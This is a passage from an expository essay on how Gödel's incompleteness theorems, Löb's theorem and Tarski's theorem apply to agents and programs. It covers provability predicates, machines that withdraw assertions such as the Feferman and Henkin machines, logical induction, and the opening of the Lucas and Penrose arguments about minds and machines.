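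Schwarz suspected that something weaker than positive introspection would be enough for D3. Kurahashi proved in a 2025 paper that, given D2, Löb's theorem still holds if we replace D3 with a weaker condition such as □□A → □□□A. Kurahashi also showed that the second incompleteness theorem still holds if we keep D3 but replace D2 with two weaker conditions: if two sentences are equivalent, the theory proves that one is provable exactly when the other is, and the conjunction of any two provable sentences is provable.

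Deriving the theorem from the conditions is much easier than establishing the conditions. In his talk *Löb's Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, Bailitis (2024) reports that the derivation took 20 lines in the proof-checking software Coq. His most intricate proof, of D2 for a particular predicate, took about 400 lines, and he left D3 for future work.

### "My mathematical beliefs are consistent"

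Schwarz first took his result to show that he can't consistently believe that his mathematical beliefs are consistent. But on 17 April 2026, a commenter he addresses as Alexander pointed out that the thought "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" is about a person, so it need not be a mathematical belief. Suppose someone has only one mathematical belief, that 0 = 0, and also thinks their mathematical beliefs are consistent. Then B applies only to "0 = 0", and ¬BC(⌜0 = S0⌝) isn't among their mathematical beliefs.

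We could close the gap by assuming that anyone who has the thought also believes the arithmetical sentence, but the commenter considers this assumption problematic. Schwarz agreed that his argument had a gap. He still suspects there is a real paradox here, because it already seems odd to him that B\* can't contain the sentence. The commenter agreed that this is surprising.

I think the commenter is right about the gap. The arithmetical sentence describes the beliefs through a particular formula. That formula may refer to a program that lists the beliefs, but a person can think about their own beliefs without knowing which program that is. Someone who interprets the agent could still stipulate a decoder that turns "my mathematical beliefs are consistent" into ¬BC(⌜0 = S0⌝). The theorem would then apply, but only to the agent under that decoder.

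The commenter also argued that he doesn't believe the arithmetical sentence anyway, for a reason unrelated to provability. He has only finitely many arithmetical beliefs, so the obvious formula for B(x) is the long list "x = n₁ or x = n₂ or …", where the numbers are the codes of his beliefs. A sentence normally has a larger code than any number whose numeral it contains. Since ¬BC(⌜0 = S0⌝) contains the whole list, its code is larger than any code on the list, so it can't be one of his beliefs. He noted that a more efficient coding might avoid this. The program that prints its own consistency sentence avoids it differently, because its formula describes how the program produces its output instead of listing the output.

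### Many descriptions of one theory

The first incompleteness theorem requires only a formula that correctly defines the set of theorems. The second also depends on how the formula defines that set. *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem* (2020) argues that whether the second theorem holds depends on five choices: the base theory, the way of expressing consistency, the provability predicate, the numbering, and the formula that describes the axioms.

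Bailitis distinguishes two kinds of provability predicate for a theory T. A predicate □ is "external" if T proves A exactly when T proves □A. It is "internal" if it also satisfies D1, D2 and D3. A theory has an external predicate if it contains enough arithmetic and a program can list its theorems, but that predicate may not be internal.

His example, due to the logician Andrzej Mostowski, adds "and x is not the code of 0 = S0" to the ordinary provability predicate for PA. If PA is consistent, this excludes nothing, so the new formula is true of exactly the same sentences. PA trivially proves that 0 = S0 does not satisfy the new formula. D2 fails because PA can't rule out that "if A, then 0 = S0" and A are both provable for some A, while the new formula excludes 0 = S0 by definition.

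Mostowski's trick doesn't work if we express consistency as "no sentence is provable together with its negation". If PA were inconsistent, it would prove both 0 = 0 and its negation, and Mostowski's formula would be true of both. So PA can't prove this version of consistency for Mostowski's formula either.

Rosser's predicate is harder to dismiss. It means "there is a proof of x, and no proof of not-x up to that point", where we order proofs by their code numbers. If PA is consistent, a sentence with a proof has no proof of its negation anywhere, so Rosser's predicate is also true of exactly PA's theorems. Yet PA proves that 0 = S0 is not provable in Rosser's sense:

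1. PA proves 0 ≠ S0. Let n be the code of some proof of it.
2. If y is the code of a proof of 0 = S0 with no proof of 0 ≠ S0 up to that point, then y is less than n.
3. There are only finitely many numbers less than n. PA can check each one and prove that it doesn't code a proof of 0 = S0.
4. So PA proves that there is no such y.

The argument works for any sentence that PA refutes. It does not show whether PA has a proof of 0 = S0 with a code larger than n, which is what we need to know to determine whether PA is consistent.

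Since PA proves this "consistency" statement, Rosser's predicate can't satisfy all three conditions. It always satisfies D1, so D2 or D3 must fail. Which of them fails depends on how we number proofs, because the numbering affects whether a proof of x comes before a proof of not-x. Kurahashi reports that Toshiyasu Arai constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy D2 and others that satisfy D3, and that David Guaspari and Robert Solovay found some that satisfy neither.

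D2 can fail for Rosser's predicate even though PA's theorems are closed under modus ponens. If PA were inconsistent, the proofs of "if A, then B" and of A might come before any proof of their negations, while a proof of not-B came before any proof of B. Rosser's predicate would then be true of "if A, then B" and of A but not of B. This doesn't happen if PA is consistent, but D2 requires PA to prove that it doesn't happen.

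Changing the consistency statement doesn't always help. For some Rosser predicates, PA proves that no sentence and its negation are both provable. Cheng mentions another Rosser predicate, constructed by Kurahashi, for which PA proves that 0 = S0 is unprovable but doesn't prove this stronger statement. For the ordinary predicate, PA proves that the two statements are equivalent.

We can also change how we describe the axioms while keeping the same predicate for logical proofs. Feferman found a Π1 description of PA's axioms with which PA proves its own consistency. The resulting provability predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3. The construction has a counterpart in a machine that withdraws assertions.

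### Which description is right for an agent

The weakest reasonable requirement is that the formula correctly pick out the theorems. *On the Invariance of Gödel's Second Theorem with regard to Numberings* uses a condition of this kind, due to Georg Kreisel, as a minimal requirement. Rosser's predicate meets this condition, so anyone who wants to exclude that predicate needs a further reason.

Requiring D1, D2 and D3 would exclude Rosser's predicate, but it may look like choosing a description because it gives the theorem we want. D2 has a better justification, at least when we are describing a closure. We construct the closure to contain everything that follows from its members. If PA can't prove this using a given formula, the formula leaves out something we know about the set from how we built it.

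Another criterion is resemblance, on which a formal sentence expresses consistency if it is built like the informal statement of consistency. For an agent, we can compare the formula with the program. Consider two programs that search through PA's proofs in order:

- The plain program prints the last line of every proof it finds.
- The cautious program does the same, but skips a sentence if it has already found a proof of its negation.

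If PA is consistent, the cautious program never skips anything, so the two programs print the same sentences in the same order. The ordinary provability predicate describes the plain program's output, and Rosser's predicate describes the cautious program's. PA can prove that the cautious program never prints "0 = S0", but can't prove this for the plain program.

If a cautious program really performs Rosser's check, Rosser's predicate correctly describes the set of sentences it prints, but not what it is committed to. If PA were inconsistent, the program would avoid printing "0 = S0", but it could print other sentences that together imply it. To describe the commitments, we substitute Rosser's predicate for B(x) in Schwarz's formula. Because Rosser's predicate is Σ1, the resulting BC(x) satisfies D1, D2 and D3, so PA can't prove that no contradiction follows from what the program prints.

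Feferman proposed a way to avoid checking the three conditions for every new predicate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he fixed one standard formula for proofs in first-order logic and required the formula for the axioms to be Σ1. If a consistent theory contains PA and is described this way, it doesn't prove the consistency statement built from these two formulas. This suits agents well because we treat the agent's assertions as axioms, along with those of PA, and "M eventually outputs x" is automatically Σ1.

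Even then, the same theory can have more than one description. Suppose a program prints PA's axioms one by one and, in between, searches for a contradiction in ordinary set theory. If it finds one, it prints "0 = S0". If set theory is consistent, the program prints only PA's axioms, and its theory is PA. Set theory proves that PA is consistent but doesn't prove that this program's theory is consistent, because that would amount to proving that set theory itself is consistent.

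Two agents can have the same theory but different consistency statements, one much harder to prove than the other. If we ask what an agent can prove about itself, the natural choice is the formula we get from its program. If we ask only about the theory, we should use a standard description of its axioms. A result about one description carries over to the other only if the theory proves the two equivalent, which it may not do even when both are true of the same sentences.

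### What each theorem requires

The six theorems differ a good deal in what they require of an agent's outputs. The Turing-Kleene theorem requires only a list of true claims that particular programs never halt. At the other extreme, the proof of Löb's theorem uses D1, D2 and D3 throughout. It uses enumerability only to establish D1 and D3, so the theorem also applies to an agent that satisfies D1 and D3 for another reason, such as an introspective agent that accepts the principle of introspection.

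Tarski's theorem, which doesn't need enumerability, follows from the diagonal lemma. Suppose T had a formula Tr(x) for which it proved Tr(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. The lemma, applied to ¬Tr(x), gives a sentence L for which T proves L ↔ ¬Tr(⌜L⌝). T also proves Tr(⌜L⌝) ↔ L, so it is inconsistent.

In the table, "Q" is Robinson arithmetic, and the row for Tarski's theorem is about theories, not about the set of arithmetical truths.

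| Theorem | Must a program list the theory? | Must we add consequences? | Arithmetic | Consistency or soundness | Description of the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-Kleene | yes | no | none | every claim that a program never halts is true | none |
| First incompleteness, with Gödel's sentence | yes | yes | Q | consistent, so that the theory doesn't prove the sentence; also Σ1-sound, so that it doesn't refute it | any Σ1 formula true of exactly the theorems |
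| Rosser's version of the first theorem | yes | yes | Q | consistent | none in the statement; the proof uses Rosser's predicate |
| Second incompleteness | yes, unless D1 and D3 hold for another reason | yes | PA in the version proved here | consistent | a formula that satisfies D1, D2 and D3 |
| Löb | yes, unless D1 and D3 hold for another reason | yes | PA in the version proved here | neither | a formula that satisfies D1, D2 and D3 |
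| Tarski | no | yes | Q | consistent | none |

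## Agents that withdraw assertions or report probabilities

One of the two programs that could have printed the six-line log asserts "21 is prime" and corrects itself two lines later. Putting both sentences in its output set makes the closure useless, so it seems fairer to count only the assertions it never withdraws. Other agents only report probabilities, so we have to decide how to interpret those probabilities before we have a theory.

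### The limit theory

Suppose that the decoder recognises withdrawals as well as assertions. The agent's limit theory then consists of the sentences that it eventually asserts and never withdraws again. Kaså (2017), in *Truth and Proof in the Long Run*, speaks of what is provable "in the long run". A sentence that the agent keeps asserting and withdrawing forever is not in the limit theory. The agent has to make the withdrawals itself, because a decoder that deleted assertions whenever they clashed with later ones would violate locality.

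Jeroslow (1975), in *Experimental Logics and Δ⁰₂-Theories*, introduced a general model of such agents. As Godziszewski, in *Experimental Logic as a Model of Developement of Mathematical Knowledge*, presents it, an experimental logic is a decidable relation H(t, x, y), meaning that at time t the agent accepts y as a justification of the sentence x. Three definitions go with it:

- A sentence is recurring if, after any given time, the agent will again accept some justification of it.
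- A sentence is stable if, from some time on, the agent always accepts one particular justification of it.
- The logic is convergent if every recurring sentence is stable.

Hájek (1977), in *Experimental logics and Π30 theories*, leaves out the justifications and calls a sentence stable if the agent always accepts it from some point on. If an agent always accepts "21 is not prime" but never stops changing the proof, the sentence is stable by Hájek's definition but only recurring by Jeroslow's.

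An ordinary program can have a limit theory that no program can list. For example, a program can go through all pairs (q, n), assert "program q never halts on n" for each pair, and simulate all these computations side by side. If one of them halts, the program withdraws the corresponding claim. It withdraws each claim at most once, and the claims that survive are exactly the true ones, which no program can list, by the Turing-Kleene theorem. Savelyev (2020), in *Incompleteness for Stably Consistent Formal Systems*, constructs a similar program for polynomials that have no whole-number roots.

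Every step of the non-halting program is computable, but nobody can compute which of its current assertions are final, because it may withdraw a claim even after a million years of simulation.

### The class Δ2 and the limit lemma

Logicians count quantifiers to measure how far such sets are from being listable. A Σ2 formula has the form "for some number a, every number b passes this mechanical test", and a Π2 formula has the form "for every number a, some number b passes this mechanical test". A set is Δ2, also written Δ⁰₂, if both a Σ2 formula and a Π2 formula define it.

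By the limit lemma, which Joseph Shoenfield published in 1959, a set is Δ2 if and only if some program decides membership in the limit. Given an object x and a stage s, the program outputs "yes" or "no". For every x, the output must eventually stop changing as s increases, and the final output must be correct.

Such a program makes the set Δ2, because "x is in the set" can be defined in two equivalent ways. It means that every answer is "yes" from some stage on, which is Σ2, and also that there is another "yes" after every stage, which is Π2.

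For the converse, suppose a set is Δ2. Then one Σ2 formula defines the set and another defines its complement, because the negation of a Π2 formula is Σ2. For any x, exactly one of the two formulas has a witness, a number a that passes the test for every b. The program puts the candidate witnesses for both formulas into a single list and tests the first one against b = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Whenever a candidate fails, it moves on to the next. It answers "yes" while testing a candidate for membership and "no" while testing one for non-membership. It eventually reaches a real witness, which never fails, so the answer never changes again.

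The sets of theorems of convergent experimental logics are therefore exactly the Δ2 sets. These include every computably enumerable set, because a program can output "no" until the object appears in the set's enumeration, then switch to "yes". They also include the set of non-halting program-input pairs.

If programs need not converge, more sets can be stable outputs. Savelyev observes that the stable output of a program is always Σ2, and asks whether every Σ2 set is the stable output of some program. It is, because a program can assert x while it tests a candidate witness, and each time a candidate fails, withdraw x and assert it again with the next candidate. If x has no witness, the program withdraws and reasserts x forever, so x is not in the stable output.

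### Jeroslow's incompleteness result

Jeroslow's theorem states that if an experimental logic is consistent and convergent, and its theorems include those of PA and are closed under first-order reasoning, then some true Π1 sentence is not a theorem of the logic.

Salehi and Seraji (2015) point out in *Gödel–Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non–Recursively Enumerable Theories* that Jeroslow's result is not an incompleteness theorem, since the logic may prove the negation of the true Π1 sentence it misses. PA has complete, consistent Δ2 extensions, but the result shows that none of them contains all the true Π1 sentences.

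The proof is a version of Gödel's argument. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence G that PA proves equivalent to "the agent does not settle on asserting G". Suppose the limit theory contains every true Π1 sentence.

1. If the agent settles on asserting G, there is a stage t such that "from stage t on, the agent asserts G" is true. This sentence is Π1, so the limit theory contains it. It implies that the agent settles on G, which is equivalent to not-G. The limit theory then contains both G and not-G and is inconsistent.
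2. If the agent doesn't settle on asserting G, then by convergence there is a stage t such that "from stage t on, the agent does not assert G" is true. This is also Π1, so the limit theory contains it. It implies G. Since the limit theory is closed, it contains G, so the agent settles on asserting G after all.

Both cases are impossible, so some true Π1 sentence is missing. The proof shows that it is a sentence stating that the agent has reached its final verdict on G.

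If the limit theory proves no false Σ1 sentences, it also doesn't refute the true Π1 sentence it fails to prove, because the negation of that sentence is a false Σ1 sentence. The theory is then incomplete.

The non-halting program isn't a counterexample to Jeroslow's theorem, because its surviving assertions aren't closed under deduction. It seems to be one because it converges and PA can translate every Π1 sentence into a claim that some program never halts. The deductive closure of its surviving assertions over PA contains every true Π1 sentence, so by Jeroslow's theorem it can't be Δ2. Godziszewski derives this as a corollary.

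So no convergent agent asserts this closure. Savelyev shows how to convert any program into one whose stable output is the closure of the original's stable output. If we apply this conversion here, the new program must assert and withdraw some sentence forever. It may repeatedly derive the sentence from a claim that it later withdraws, using a new claim each time. A program can list the closure of an agent's output when the agent's assertions are final, but when an agent withdraws assertions, the closure of its limit set can be more complicated than the set itself.

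### The Feferman machine

The agents described so far withdraw a claim when a computation refutes it. Visser describes a machine that instead gives up axioms when they lead to a contradiction. He calls it the Feferman machine because it is based on Feferman's description of PA's axioms, under which PA proves its own consistency.

The machine keeps a number ν, which starts at ∞, and a list of proofs. It displays the conclusion of every proof on the list. It uses only axioms whose code numbers are less than ν. In stage n + 1, it checks whether n is the code of a proof from these axioms:

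- If n isn't the code of such a proof, the machine goes on to the next stage.
- If n is the code of such a proof and the conclusion isn't 0 = S0, it adds the proof to the list.
- If n is the code of such a proof and the conclusion is 0 = S0, it finds the largest code number a of any axiom in the proof and changes ν to a. It then removes every proof that uses this axiom or a later one.

(Visser's instructions remove only the proofs that use the axiom with number a, but he also requires every proof on the list to use only axioms below ν.)

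Consider three axioms, with 1, 2 and 3 as their code numbers:

1. 17 is prime
2. 21 is not prime
3. 21 is prime

Real proofs have enormous codes, but suppose that the numbers from 0 to 8 code the proofs in this table.

| Stage | Number examined | What it codes | ν afterwards | Change to the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | | ∞ | starts empty |
| 1 | 0 | "17 is prime", from axiom 1 | ∞ | adds "17 is prime" |
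| 2 | 1 | "21 is prime", from axiom 3 | ∞ | adds "21 is prime" |
| 3 | 2 | not a proof | ∞ | none |
| 4 | 3 | "17 or 21 is prime", from axiom 3 | ∞ | adds "17 or 21 is prime" |
| 5 | 4 | "17 or 21 is prime", from axiom 1 | ∞ | adds a second copy |
| 6 | 5 | "21 is not prime", from axiom 2 | ∞ | adds "21 is not prime" |
| 7 | 6 | 0 = S0, from axioms 2 and 3 | 3 | removes "21 is prime" and one copy of "17 or 21 is prime" |
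| 8 | 7 | "17 and 21 are prime", from axioms 1 and 3 | 3 | none, because axiom 3 is no longer in use |
| 9 | 8 | "17 is prime and 21 is not", from axioms 1 and 2 | 3 | adds the conclusion |

After stage 6 the display is contradictory, and it stays that way until the machine finds a proof of 0 = S0. From stage 7 on, the machine uses only axioms 1 and 2, which are consistent, so it never withdraws anything again. Its limit theory contains exactly what follows from these two axioms.

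The procedure guarantees consistency but not truth. The machine dropped the false axiom only because that axiom came last. If "21 is prime" had been axiom 2 and "21 is not prime" axiom 3, the machine would have kept the false one. It would also have dropped a fourth axiom, "19 is prime", which had nothing to do with the contradiction.

Let T be a theory in the language of arithmetic that extends PA and has a decidable set of axioms (Visser requires a slightly stronger form of decidability), and let T\* be the limit theory of its Feferman machine. If T is consistent, the machine never finds a proof of 0 = S0, so it withdraws nothing and displays exactly T's theorems. T\* is therefore the same set of sentences as T.

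Yet T proves that T\* is consistent. The argument is short enough to give in full:

1. ν only ever goes down. A number can't go down forever, so ν eventually stops changing.
2. Suppose that 0 = S0 followed from the axioms below the final value of ν. The machine would examine a proof of this at some stage.
3. At that stage it would change ν to the number of an axiom in the proof, which is below the final value. This is impossible.

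So T proves the consistency of a theory that is in fact T. This doesn't contradict the second incompleteness theorem, because T can't prove that T\* is T. If T could prove that the machine never withdraws anything, it would also prove Con(T), since an inconsistency in T would force a withdrawal. An agent of this kind can prove that whatever it ends up asserting is consistent, but not that it will never have to withdraw an assertion.

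### Which derivability condition fails

"T\* proves A" means that from some stage on the machine always displays A. This provability predicate satisfies D1 and D2 but not D3.

D2 holds because T can prove that T\* contains everything that follows from the axioms below the final value of ν.

For D1, suppose T proves A using only axioms up to number k. T also proves that the axioms up to k are consistent, because a theory that extends PA in the language of arithmetic can prove the consistency of any finite number of its own axioms. Visser notes that this step depends on that special feature of such theories. T can therefore prove that ν always stays above k and that the proof of A stays on the list. It can prove this for each particular k, but it can't prove that ν stays at ∞.

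D3 would require T to prove that if T\* proves A, then T\* proves that T\* proves A. If T were inconsistent, ν would end up at some finite value, and T\* would have only finitely many axioms. These might be enough to prove A but too weak to prove their own consistency, and then T\* might be unable to prove that the machine will go on displaying A. T can't prove that this doesn't happen. Visser's example of a sentence for which D3 fails is the Gödel sentence built from T\*'s own provability predicate.

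Visser's *Peano's Smart Children* (1989) describes the same system for PA without referring to stages. A proof counts only if the axioms up to the largest one it uses are consistent with each other.

If PA is consistent, the Feferman machine for PA displays the same sentences as a plain program that lists PA's theorems, just as the cautious program did. Visser still thinks it is fair to say that the Feferman machine does something different, because it can withdraw theorems even if it never has to. He seems right, but the machine's program doesn't settle which set we should describe. We can describe the sentences that the machine displays permanently, and PA then proves that they are consistent. We can also describe the sentences that it displays at some time, but that description is Σ1, so PA can't prove that their closure is consistent.

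### The Henkin machine

A Feferman machine for PA ends up with PA, which is incomplete. Visser mentions another machine, the Henkin machine, whose limit theory is a complete and consistent extension of PA. He doesn't spell out its instructions, but a standard construction works like this:

1. List all sentences of arithmetic as S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on.
2. Start by accepting every sentence on the list, and search for contradictions between PA and the choices made so far.
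3. If PA and the choices for S₁, …, Sₖ lead to a contradiction, take the smallest such k, replace Sₖ with its negation, and start again with all the later sentences.

The choice for S₁ changes at most once. After that, the choice for S₂ can change at most once more, and so on, so every choice eventually becomes final. If PA is consistent, the set of final choices is also consistent and contains each sentence or its negation.

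No program can list this limit theory, so the first incompleteness theorem doesn't apply to it. Jeroslow's result still does, and it implies that the theory lacks some true Π1 sentence. Since the theory is complete, it contains that sentence's negation, so the machine settles on a false claim that some number passes a mechanical test.

We can even narrow down a falsehood in this theory to one of two sentences. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "the Henkin machine does not settle on G". If the machine settles on G, then G is false. If it settles on not-G, then it doesn't settle on G, so G is true and not-G is false. Visser notes that nobody knows which of G and not-G is true, and that the answer could depend on details of the implementation.

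### Dialectical systems

The Italian logician Roberto Magari developed a similar idea in the 1970s, at about the same time as Jeroslow. *Trial and Error Mathematics* (Amidei, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) describes his dialectical systems, which have three components: an operator that derives consequences from any finite set of statements, a statement that serves as the contradiction, and a function that proposes every statement in a fixed order.

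The system accepts proposals one by one. When it derives a contradiction, it finds the shortest initial part of its list of proposals that leads to that contradiction, discards the last statement in that part, and proposes the later ones again. Its final theses are the statements it accepts from some stage on.

A p-dialectical system replaces a discarded statement with a revised one. A q-dialectical system drops a statement that leads to a contradiction and revises one that leads to a milder problem, which Amidei and colleagues call a counterexample. Unlike discarding, revision can go on forever, in which case the system never settles on the statement it is revising or any later one.

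Amidei and colleagues prove that the final theses contain exactly one of each sentence and its negation if the operator obeys classical logic, the system is consistent, and no revision goes on forever. If PA is also built into the operator, all these systems settle on a complete, consistent extension of PA, as the Henkin machine does. Jeroslow's result again implies that some of the sentences they settle on are false.

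They also found that dialectical and q-dialectical systems produce the same complete theories, but that some p-dialectical system produces a complete extension of PA that no system of the other two kinds can. A program can calculate in advance a limit on how many times a dialectical system will switch between accepting and withdrawing a given statement, but a p-dialectical system may switch so often that no such limit is computable.

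The outcome depends on the order of the proposals. If PA neither proves nor refutes A, a system ends up with whichever of A and not-A it proposes first. In theories of belief revision, an agent gives up the belief with the least epistemic value. Amidei and colleagues acknowledge that their systems don't rank statements this way and instead reject the one that came last.

### Stably consistent systems

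Feferman and Henkin machines show that consistency isn't enough to extend Gödel's theorems to limit theories. A consistent limit theory can be complete, and it can prove its own consistency. Savelyev derives incompleteness from stronger assumptions.

He calls a program stably consistent if the sentences it asserts and never withdraws again are consistent. It is stably 1-consistent if, in addition, these sentences never imply that some number passes a mechanical test while also implying, for each number separately, that it fails. Stable 2-consistency is the same condition for Π1 tests.

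Savelyev proves that if the stable sentences include Robinson arithmetic, we can construct from the program a sentence that they don't prove if the program is stably 1-consistent, and don't refute if it is stably 2-consistent. If the stable sentences include PA and the program is stably 1-consistent, they don't prove that the program is stably 1-consistent. Neither result requires the program to converge.

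Both machines fit these results. The Feferman machine for PA can prove its own consistency but not its own 1-consistency. The Henkin machine decides every sentence and is not 1-consistent, because it settles on a false claim that some number passes a test and also settles, for each number, on the true claim that the number fails the test.

The table compares four theories, assuming that PA is sound.

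| Limit theory | Can a program list it? | Sound | Complete | Contains every true Π1 sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feferman machine for PA | yes | yes | no | no |
| Henkin machine for PA | no | no | yes | no |
| Non-halting program, closed with PA | no | yes | no | yes |
| All true sentences of arithmetic | no | yes | yes | yes |

No program has the theory in the last row as its limit theory, because a Σ2 formula defines the stable output of any program and, by Tarski's theorem, no formula defines arithmetical truth.

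### Probabilities above a threshold

For an agent that reports probabilities, the obvious rule is to count a sentence as asserted if the agent gives it a probability above some threshold, say 0.99. A program can apply this rule to one output at a time, so the rule meets the constraints on decoders. However, the resulting assertions aren't closed under conjunction.

Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 lottery tickets wins, and each has the same chance. For each ticket, the agent gives the sentence "this ticket loses" a probability of 0.999, so it asserts all 1,000 sentences. The conjunction of the first nine has a probability of 0.991, so the agent asserts that too. It doesn't assert the conjunction of the first ten, because the probability of 0.99 isn't above the threshold. The conjunction of all 1,000 has a probability of 0, because some ticket wins.

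The agent also asserts that some ticket wins, so its assertions are jointly inconsistent and their classical closure contains every sentence. The inconsistency comes entirely from the rule that turned the agent's probabilities into assertions.

Closure can be a problem even when the assertions are consistent. If an agent asserts 100 independent claims and gives each a probability just above 0.99, the probability that they are all true is about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. All of them could be true, so the closure may well be consistent, but it would commit the agent to a conjunction that the agent considers more likely false than true.

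A lottery with enough tickets causes the same problem at any threshold below 1. A threshold of exactly 1 works if the probabilities are coherent, which here means they obey the laws of probability and give every theorem of PA probability 1. If A and B both have probability 1, so does their conjunction, and so does everything they imply. The sentences with probability 1 then form a consistent theory.

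No program can compute coherent probabilities for all sentences of arithmetic. If one could, we could go through the sentences one by one and choose either the sentence or its negation, whichever we first find to have a probability above ⅓ given our earlier choices. At least one of them always does, since the two probabilities add up to 1. Our choices would always have a positive joint probability, so they would be consistent with PA. Together they would form a complete and consistent extension of PA that a program can list, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

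### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) therefore requires coherence only in the limit. The paper's program, a logical inductor, publishes prices between 0 and 1 for sentences each day, and these prices serve as its probabilities. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true. The program must set its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

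The base theory has to be consistent, computably enumerable and able to represent computations, so we can use PA. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a program exists, that the probability it assigns to each sentence converges, and that the limits are coherent, so every theorem of PA has a limit of 1. They also prove that a sentence has a limit below 1 if PA doesn't prove it and above 0 if PA doesn't refute it. The sentences with limit probability 1 are therefore exactly the theorems of PA.

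The traders explain why:

- Suppose PA proves A. Once the proof turns up, a share in A is certain to pay 1. If the price kept falling below 0.99, a trader could buy at every dip and make an unlimited profit.
- Suppose PA doesn't prove A. If the price of A approached 1, the price of not-A would approach 0. A trader could buy one share in not-A at a price of at most ½, another at ¼, another at ⅛, and so on, and never spend more than 1 in total. PA never rules out not-A, and if not-A held, these shares would pay an unlimited amount. The criterion forbids this.

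Read this way, a logical inductor has the same theory as a program that lists PA's theorems, and Gödel's theorems apply to it as usual. If PA is sound, the probability the inductor assigns to Con(PA) converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. The Henkin machine, by contrast, must eventually settle on either Con(PA) or its negation.

By contrast, the set of sentences with prices above 0.99 on a particular day is finite, so it omits nearly all theorems. It may also contain falsehoods and be inconsistent with PA. For example, three consecutive digits of π at a position that nobody has computed have 1,000 possible values, from 000 to 999. If the inductor has learned to treat such digits as random, it gives "the digits are not 000" a price of about 0.999, and does the same for the other 999 values. With a threshold of 0.99, it asserts all 1,000 sentences, although PA refutes exactly one of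 them. This is a purely arithmetical version of the lottery example. Once the inductor learns the digits, the price of the false sentence falls and the inductor in effect withdraws it.

We can therefore treat the inductor as an agent that asserts a sentence while its price is above 0.99 and withdraws it when the price drops. In the limit, it asserts every sentence whose price converges to more than 0.99. Some of these are not theorems of PA. There are infinitely many mutually exclusive sentences that are each consistent with PA, and the limits of their prices are all positive but add up to at most 1. So at least one of them has a limit below 0.01, and its negation has a limit above 0.99 although PA doesn't prove it. This larger set may not be closed under conjunction, so we may have to close it to get a theory, and closing it may make it inconsistent.

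We could also avoid thresholds by reading each report as a statement about the program, such as "on day 5, program R gave A a price of 0.999". Running R verifies any true statement of this kind, so PA proves them all. If PA is the base theory, the agent's theory is then just PA, and the agent never has to withdraw anything. But the agent now asserts only statements about R's prices, and not A itself.

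## Test case: Gödelian arguments about minds and machines

In 1941 the logician Emil Post wrote that once someone has built a machine to do logic, we can prove a theorem that it does not prove. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, reports that Post later concluded this shows only that people cannot build a machine that does all the thinking they can, not that people aren't machines.

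J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose drew the stronger conclusion. Each of their arguments has a premise, labeled "bridge" in the lists below, that leads from "is a program" to "has a consistent or sound theory".

### Lucas's argument

Lucas argues like this:

1. Suppose that a mind is a certain machine.
2. (Bridge) The arithmetical statements that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of a consistent formal system F that contains simple arithmetic.
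3. By Gödel's first theorem, F doesn't prove its Gödel sentence G(F), so the machine can't produce G(F) as true.
4. The mind can see that G(F) is true.
5. So the mind can do something that the machine can't, and it is not that machine.
6. The same argument works for any other machine.

The bridge requires someone to have already chosen the assertions, translated them and added their consequences. Feferman's recasting then supplies a formal system but doesn't guarantee that the system is consistent. Step 4 again requires consistency, because Gödel's proof shows only that if F is consistent, then G(F) is true. In his later retrospective *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas (2003) concedes that Turing's theorem applies directly to Turing machines, whereas Gödel's "doesn't so naturally or obviously apply to machines".

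Lucas treats the dispute as a game in which the mechanist moves first by naming a machine. If the mechanist then adds the Gödel sentence G(F) to F as an axiom, the result is a new machine with a new Gödel sentence. A machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences automatically must follow some finite rule, and the system that includes this rule has a further Gödel sentence. Adding G(F) preserves consistency if F is sound, but may not if F is only consistent. In Feferman's counterexample, aimed at Penrose, F is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". This F is consistent, but adding G(F) makes it inconsistent, because G(F) implies that PA is consistent.

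Perhaps Lucas could apply Gödel's construction to every machine, without checking which ones are consistent. Krajewski proves a general theorem that anyone who does this systematically becomes inconsistent. A simple version resembles Cheng's proof that no program can pick out the consistent machines. Suppose a program supplies, for every machine whose sentences are consistent, a sentence that the machine doesn't produce. If the program's own sentences were consistent, a machine that lists them all would be consistent too, and the program would have to supply a sentence missing from that list. This is impossible, so the program's sentences are inconsistent.

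To avoid this, Lucas has to know which machines are consistent. No program can determine this for every machine, so if he assumes that he can, he is assuming that he is not a program.

### Lucas on machines that correct themselves

Hilary Putnam suggested that human beings might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answers that our contradictions are more like a machine's occasional malfunctions than its normal operation. He adds that an inconsistent system would assert anything, while people are selective. But a program can also be selective, even if every sentence follows from its assertions.

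Lucas also considers machines that deal with contradictions by rule. One rejects the longer of two conflicting proofs, and another rejects whichever axiom comes last in some order. He finds this irrational because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and refuse it on another. A mind that finds that an axiom leads to a contradiction rejects the axiom altogether, but so does the Feferman machine.

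The logician Hartley Rogers proposed a machine that provisionally adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and drops any that lead to a contradiction. Lucas objects that it might adopt the negation of its Gödel sentence and so be consistent but wrong. This is a good objection, and the Henkin machine does settle on some falsehood. But Lucas also claims that we can apply Gödel's method to Rogers's machine as long as it follows definite rules. His footnote relies on a version of the theorem that assumes a program can list the added axioms. A program can list every statement the machine ever adopts, but perhaps no program can list exactly the ones it never drops.

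If a very complicated machine answered its Gödel question correctly, Lucas would also say that it was no longer a machine. This defence protects his conclusion only by changing what "machine" means.

### Penrose's first argument

Penrose used a Gödelian argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). The later version rests on the Turing-Kleene theorem:

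1. Suppose that mathematicians use a program A to establish that particular computations never halt.
2. (Bridge) A is sound, meaning that every conclusion of this kind is true.
3. By the Turing-Kleene theorem, there is a number k such that program k never halts on input k, but A doesn't establish this.
4. Anyone who knows that A is sound can follow the proof and conclude that program k never halts on k.
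5. So if mathematicians know that A is sound, they can establish something that A can't, which contradicts step 1.

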